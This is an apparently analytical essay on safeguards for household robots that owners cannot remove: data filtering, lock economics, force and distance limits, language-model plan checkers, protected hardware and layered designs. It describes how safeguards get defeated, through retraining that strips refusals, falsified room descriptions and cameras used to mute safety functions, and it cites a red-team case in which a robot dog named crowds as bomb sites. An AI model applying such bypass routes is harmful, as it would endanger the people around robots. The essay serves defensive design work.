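In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge, in this case biology related to weapons, out of their models from the beginning. A program searched the training documents for suspicious terms, and in one version a second AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest.

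The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very much, since their attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors and an attacker could continue for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, because the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

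Filtering has a large gap even for biology, because the filtered models could use the missing facts when researchers put them in the question. Adding another defence helped, but no combination withstood both retraining and having the facts supplied.

Filtering the training data also works much better for rare facts than for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text weren't consistently harder to retrain into misbehaving. They suspect that filtering works when an ability depends on precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, and fails when the model can piece the behaviour together from the rest of its training data.

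Most of the harm a household robot could do is of the second kind. Carrying boiling water past a child takes the same skills as carrying soup to the table, and a robot has to be able to hold a knife to cut bread. If a developer removed every demonstration with a knife or a hot pot, the robot couldn't help with dinner, and an owner could still record new demonstrations at home. Filtering out this data could also make the robot more dangerous, because it has to learn that boiling water burns in order to keep the water away from people.

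Filtering could still be worthwhile for a few things a home robot never needs to know, such as how to make a nerve agent. But none of these studies tested a model that controls a robot, and models such as π₀.₅ come with few refusals to protect. Even a perfect lock on one model wouldn't stop an owner from downloading another.

### What a lock is worth

A lock can change what most owners do even if it can be broken. With time valued at $20 an hour, carrying the pot costs the owner $243 a year. If breaking the lock takes $1,000 of equipment and 20 hours of learning, the owner would need almost six years to recover the $1,400 total. If somebody publishes a program that takes an hour to install, the owner recovers the $20 in a month. The lock is therefore a good deterrent only until there is a break that others can copy.

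The price of a similar robot without a lock limits how much a lock can deter an owner. Nobody will spend $1,400 to unlock an arm if a similar arm without a lock costs $300. A lock can deter much more on a humanoid, which costs far more to replace.

Defences that fail against a serious attacker can still protect a model from careless or half-hearted changes. When Hossain and colleagues limited retraining to 64 steps and made only 2% of the examples harmful, a defence called Booster, tuned for this weaker attack, cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Many owners will retrain a model only to teach it a new chore, and a defence that survives this would prevent some of them from accidentally removing its refusals.

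A lock also delays the first removal, which helps if the maker uses the time to reduce wrong refusals and improve the next model's hardware. The lock also makes an owner's intentions much clearer after an accident. An owner who deleted a line from a text file can say it was a mistake, but that is hard to believe from someone who bought special equipment and spent several evenings breaking a lock.

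## Can a check that cannot be removed understand the task?

Checks that are easier to lock in place generally use less information about the situation. The parts of a robot that owners find hardest to change, such as gears, fuses and small safety controllers, limit its torque, speed and position. But many of the harms that a plan checker is meant to prevent depend on other facts, such as whether the pot is hot or the cup contains bleach.

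In Barez's example, a robot pours boiling water from a kettle into a mug, then pours it the same way onto a child's hand. A safety controller that records every joint angle, speed and torque could record identical numbers both times. If it does, a check that uses only those numbers cannot prevent the burn without also stopping the robot from filling the mug.

Some kinds of context are much easier to measure. Huang and colleagues point out that the command "move forward" is safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. A check can tell these situations apart using only distances. Barez recommends such safeguards, including zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical brake for when the AI fails. A zone could keep the kettle away from the child's hand if it covered the space above the hand and the robot had detected the hand. The same zone would also stop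 the robot from filling a mug that somebody was holding out.

### Three locked checks in the kitchen

Suppose the household robot had one of these checks, and its owner couldn't remove it.

| Locked check | What it would catch | What it would miss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force limit | A hard push from the hand | Boiling water spilled on the child | A suitable motor, gear and current limit |
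| One-metre zone around people | The route past the child | Bleach poured into a cup in an empty kitchen | A way of detecting people that the owner can't change |
| Language-model checker | Many dangerous plans, even with nobody nearby | Plans it misjudges, and hazards missing from its description of the room | A large model, a reliable description of the room and current rules |

A force limit can't detect what is in the pot, so a robot strong enough to carry it can carry it over the child.

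The zone needs more equipment, but the program that enforces it can be small. Engineers often use a control barrier function, which lets the robot approach a boundary only at a speed that depends on how far away it is. In its simplest form, with h as the distance to the edge of the zone, the rule is:

speed towards the edge ≤ a × h

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) sets *a* to 0.25 per second. A robot two metres from the edge may then approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second, and one 20 centimetres away at up to 5 centimetres per second. The robot slows gradually, so it is less likely to spill the water than if it stopped suddenly.

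This zone would block the nightly route past the child, but it would also block the same route when the robot was carrying a bowl of salad, so the owner might get even more refusals than before. A robot that must always stay a metre away from people also can't hand anyone a cup or help anyone out of bed.

A language-model checker could allow the salad and refuse the boiling water. It could also catch harmful plans in which the robot never touches anyone. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) inserted harmful steps into ordinary household plans, creating risks such as fire, poisoning and the loss of important items. In one example, the robot puts medicine in a box and later throws the box away. Each step looks harmless by itself, so their checker can go through the plan step by step, tracking the relevant objects.

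The results depended heavily on the model. When judging whole plans at once, Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% of the harmful ones, while Phi-4, a compact open model, caught only 50.7%. Checking step by step helped the weaker models but made some of the stronger ones too cautious. With Grok-3-mini, it reduced the share of alarms that were correct from 92.9% to 68.9%. That share would probably be much lower in a real home, where harmful plans are rare. Popular Science quotes Shiqi Zhang, one of the developers, as calling the system "reasonably accurate", which seems fair for the better models.

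### Running the model in protected hardware

To keep owners from removing a language-model checker, a maker has to protect the checker's model as well as its rules. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) runs language models inside TrustZone, the protected part of an ARM processor. The design is meant to stop people from copying a company's model from their own phones, so it already treats the device's user as a possible attacker.

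They tested it on a small computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, of which Llama-3-8B, a text model with 8 billion parameters, took up 8.4. In a basic version that used only the main processor, the model took 11.6 seconds to start up and another 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. A list of safety rules and objects in a kitchen could be that long. The researchers then let the protected part use the computer's AI accelerator and started running the model before it had fully loaded. Across their tests, these and other changes reduced the wait for the first word by up to 91%. A reduction of that size would still leave a wait of about 15 seconds for Llama-3-8B with the 512-token prompt.

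Protection itself caused only a small part of the delay. On realistic tasks, the protected models took 5–28% longer to produce their first word than unprotected models that also loaded from storage, and then wrote 1.3–4.9% more slowly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found similarly modest slowdowns on servers, where protected processors added less than 20% to the delay and a protected Nvidia H100 card handled 4–8% less text in the same time. Most of the delay from a locked checker therefore comes from the size of the model.

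A checker that looks at the room also has to process images. The table compares TZ-LLM with recent measurements, on unprotected hardware, of vision-language models, which accept both images and text.

| Computer | Model | Protected? | Speed or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Pi 5 Plus | Llama-3-8B, text only | Yes | About 15 seconds or more before the first word of an answer to a 512-token prompt |
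| Raspberry Pi 5 with an AI accelerator | Qwen2-VL-2B | No | 17.5 tokens per second |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | Qwen2-VL-2B | No | 25.6 tokens per second |
| Nvidia L40 data-centre card | Gemma 3 27B | No | 4.1 seconds to work out the rules for one image |

The Raspberry Pi and Jetson figures come from *Seeing at the Edge* (Liao, Kondle and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests run in August 2026. At those speeds, a 100-token explanation of why a plan is dangerous would take about six seconds on the Raspberry Pi and four on the Jetson, plus the time to process the image. That delay is acceptable before the robot leaves the stove but too long once the child has started running.

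A shorter answer would be faster but might be less accurate. On 100 test images, Gemma 3 27B identified 85% of the dangerous areas and 91% of the safe ones when its answers included reasoning. Without the reasoning, those figures fell to 77% and 61%, and the delay only fell from 4.1 to 2.8 seconds. The model is also large for a home robot. Its parameters alone take up about 13.5 gigabytes, even when each is stored in 4 bits.

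A checker on the same computer would compete with the robot's own AI model for computing power. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports that π₀.₅ takes about 310 milliseconds to produce a set of movements on a Jetson Orin and 127 on the newer Jetson Thor. The maker could put the checker on a separate board instead. The accelerator that Liao and colleagues tested on the Raspberry Pi has 8 gigabytes of its own memory and left the main processor largely free. A board like that might also be easier to lock, but it would need its own secure boot and a protected connection to the motor drives, and Liao and colleagues tested neither.

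TZ-LLM doesn't defend against physical attacks on memory, which is a serious gap when the owner has the robot at home. It also doesn't guarantee that the main operating system will let the protected model run. That matters less if the motor drives require a permit for each movement, because an owner who blocked the checker would only stop the robot.

### Rules that need updating

A checker with fixed rules would be easier to lock than one that works out new rules for each room. Ravichandran and colleagues, including RoboGuard's developers, compared the two approaches in tests of a system called CORE. In one version, a language model wrote the safety rules before the robot entered the building. In the full version, a vision-language model wrote them from what the camera showed. In simulation, the robot avoided the danger in 5 of 30 unsafe runs with the fixed rules and in 28 of 30 with the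 full version.

The difference would probably be smaller in a kitchen than in CORE's simulated warehouses, hospitals and streets, because most kitchens have similar dangers. A maker can write a good rule about boiling water in advance. But someone still has to update the rules for a new appliance, or for a disabled person who wants the robot to feed them, and every update needs a signature. A robot that writes its own rules needs fewer updates, but whoever signs its software is approving a model whose rules nobody has read.

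### When the owner's software describes the room

A locked checker can work as designed and still approve a dangerous plan if its description of the room is wrong. Altaweel and colleagues assume their checker has a trusted model and the robot's current record of nearby objects. On a home robot, the owner may be able to change the software that produces this record.

If the record leaves out the child on the floor, the checker approves the route, the motor drives receive a genuine permit, and the robot carries the pot past the child. An investigator would later find that nobody had altered the checker and that, according to the log, the robot had obeyed every rule. The log could make the maker look responsible for a mistake in the owner's software. To prevent this, the log should also include which program supplied the description and, if the family agrees, a few seconds of the original sensor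 data.

The owner may not have done this deliberately. A map made in the morning won't include a child who came in at dinnertime, and an owner who installs a faster object detector may not notice that it often misses small children.

Recognising and locating things correctly is difficult even when nobody interferes. When CORE's developers tested it on a real Spot robot, it failed in 4 of 30 runs. In one, the model made a rule that was too strict. In the other three, the system failed to recognise something or put a restriction in the wrong place. Locking the model would not correct errors like these.

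The locked part could have its own simple sensors. With a thermometer in the gripper, for example, a small safety controller could apply a rule such as "keep anything hotter than 60°C a metre away from people" without using a language model. The robot could then carry salad past the child, but not boiling water. The controller would still need a reliable way to detect people, and the thermometer's readings could be misleading. An infrared thermometer tends to read too low on shiny steel, and the outside of a vacuum flask stays cool even when the tea inside is scalding. No similar sensor could detect that a cardboard box contains somebody's medicine.

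### A small locked layer and a larger editable one

A maker could combine a small locked safety component, here limiting force, speed and distance from people, with a larger layer for context that the owner can edit. The robot would carry out a movement only if both layers allowed it. If A is the set of movements that the locked layer allows and B is the set that the editable layer allows, then:

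allowed movements = A ∩ B

An owner who deletes the editable layer makes B include everything, but the robot still can't do anything outside A.

Several recent systems come close to this design, although their developers were mostly trying to combine a slow model with a fast controller. In CORE, for example, a vision-language model identifies areas to avoid, such as the floor around a warning sign or the gap between two traffic cones. Another program locates those areas in the camera image, and a fast filter keeps the robot out of them. The filter adjusts the robot's movement every tenth of a second, while the model takes several seconds to update the restrictions.

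| Test of CORE | Unsafe runs in which the robot avoided the danger | Safe runs that it completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system in simulation | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Obstacle filter alone in simulation | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Full system on a real robot | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Obstacle filter alone on a real robot | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The obstacle filter alone is roughly what would remain if the maker locked it and the owner deleted the other checks. The robot would still avoid walls and furniture, but it would go straight through a line of cones. The filter's scores of zero don't mean that it is useless, because the developers designed the unsafe tasks so that avoiding obstacles wouldn't be enough. The tests also covered only movement, not carrying hot or sharp objects.

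Some of CORE's remaining failures in simulation happened because the model identified the danger only after the robot had gone too far. CORE's safety guarantee also assumes that an area won't suddenly become unsafe while the robot is in it, but a child can run up to the robot at any moment. The locked layer therefore has to respond to people without waiting for the model.

*From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a system that might suit owners who want to add their own rules. A language module uses templates to turn an instruction into a restriction, and a filter then enforces that restriction on the robot's movements. A maker could offer only templates that add restrictions.

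Letting the owner's layer relax a limit is riskier, but it can be reasonable if the locked layer sets a maximum. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses a model to estimate how cautious a moving robot should be. The estimate changes how quickly the robot may approach obstacles, up to a cap that depends on its surroundings and speed. The model takes 0.158 seconds on average, but the controller updates every 0.0167 seconds without waiting for it. If the cap and controller were locked, the robot would have to stay within the cap even if an owner replaced the model with one that always recommended the least caution.

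Filters that act on movements are especially useful for robots that don't produce written plans. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions two earlier examples. Hu and colleagues' filter prevents collisions, and Brunke and colleagues' filter enforces restrictions based on what objects are.

Industry is also developing split designs. On 22 June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a safety system for robots. AI software on the main computer interprets camera images, while a finite state machine, a much simpler program that moves between a fixed set of states according to fixed rules, makes the safety decisions. The simpler program runs on a separate "safety island", which has its own processors, memory, power supply and clocks, according to NVIDIA's product brief.

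One of the company's examples is a forklift that loads trailers in a warehouse. Cameras around the loading area track the workers. When the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the area, the system mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions, which would otherwise keep stopping it in the narrow space. The system turns them back on if a worker enters or a camera is blocked.

This could work well in a supervised warehouse. It would be a poor model for protecting people from a robot's owner, because the cameras can make the system remove protection as well as add it. In a home, an owner who controlled the cameras could use them to mute the onboard safety functions while a child was in the room. NVIDIA also lets developers customise the program that makes the decisions. The island's high safety rating covers equipment faults, not deliberate changes by an owner.

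Even a well-designed locked layer has to allow everything the robot may legitimately do. If the robot is supposed to hand people cups of tea, the layer can't forbid it to approach them with a hot drink. An owner who deleted the contextual rules could therefore still have it carry boiling water past the child. The locked layer could make the robot move slowly and stop if the child came too close, which would make a serious burn less likely but still possible. A maker could reduce the risk further by selling a robot that never serves hot drinks and giving its locked layer stricter limits.

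### Poison, cameras and weapons

Some harms hardly depend on force, speed or distance. A robot could pour detergent into a coffee machine gently and with nobody nearby. Of the three checks, only a language-model checker has much chance of catching this. Altaweel and colleagues found that their system reliably detected most poisoning and fire hazards but had the most trouble with the loss of important items. Locking such a checker would help mainly against mistakes and misleading instructions, since someone who intends to poison people can do it without a robot.

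A robot can covertly film someone while standing still in a bedroom doorway, within every limit on its motors. The maker could wire a light to the camera so that they always came on together, but the camera has to be on whenever the robot is navigating, so a visitor couldn't tell from the light whether anyone was saving the pictures. Keeping the images inside protected hardware would help more, but the owner's AI model may need them, as π₀.₅ does. An owner could also attach a separate camera. A locked zone could at least keep the robot out of bathrooms and guest bedrooms, if the owner couldn't alter the map.

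Carrying a weapon can also look like an ordinary task. Barez and his colleagues got a commercial robot dog to identify crowds as the best places to put an explosive device. Walking to a crowd with a bomb takes the same leg movements as delivering a parcel there. A force limit would restrict how much the robot could carry, but a one-metre zone would give people almost no protection from an explosion. A language-model checker might refuse if the instructions or the camera images revealed the weapon, but it couldn't recognise one hidden in an ordinary package.

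A limit on where the robot can go might work better, because it doesn't depend on recognising the weapon. The motor drives of a household robot could, for example, stop it from moving more than a short distance from the house. The robot would need a location sensor that the owner couldn't spoof, and somebody would have to approve a new address when the family moved. The limit would also prevent the robot from collecting the owner's shopping, and it wouldn't protect anyone inside the house.
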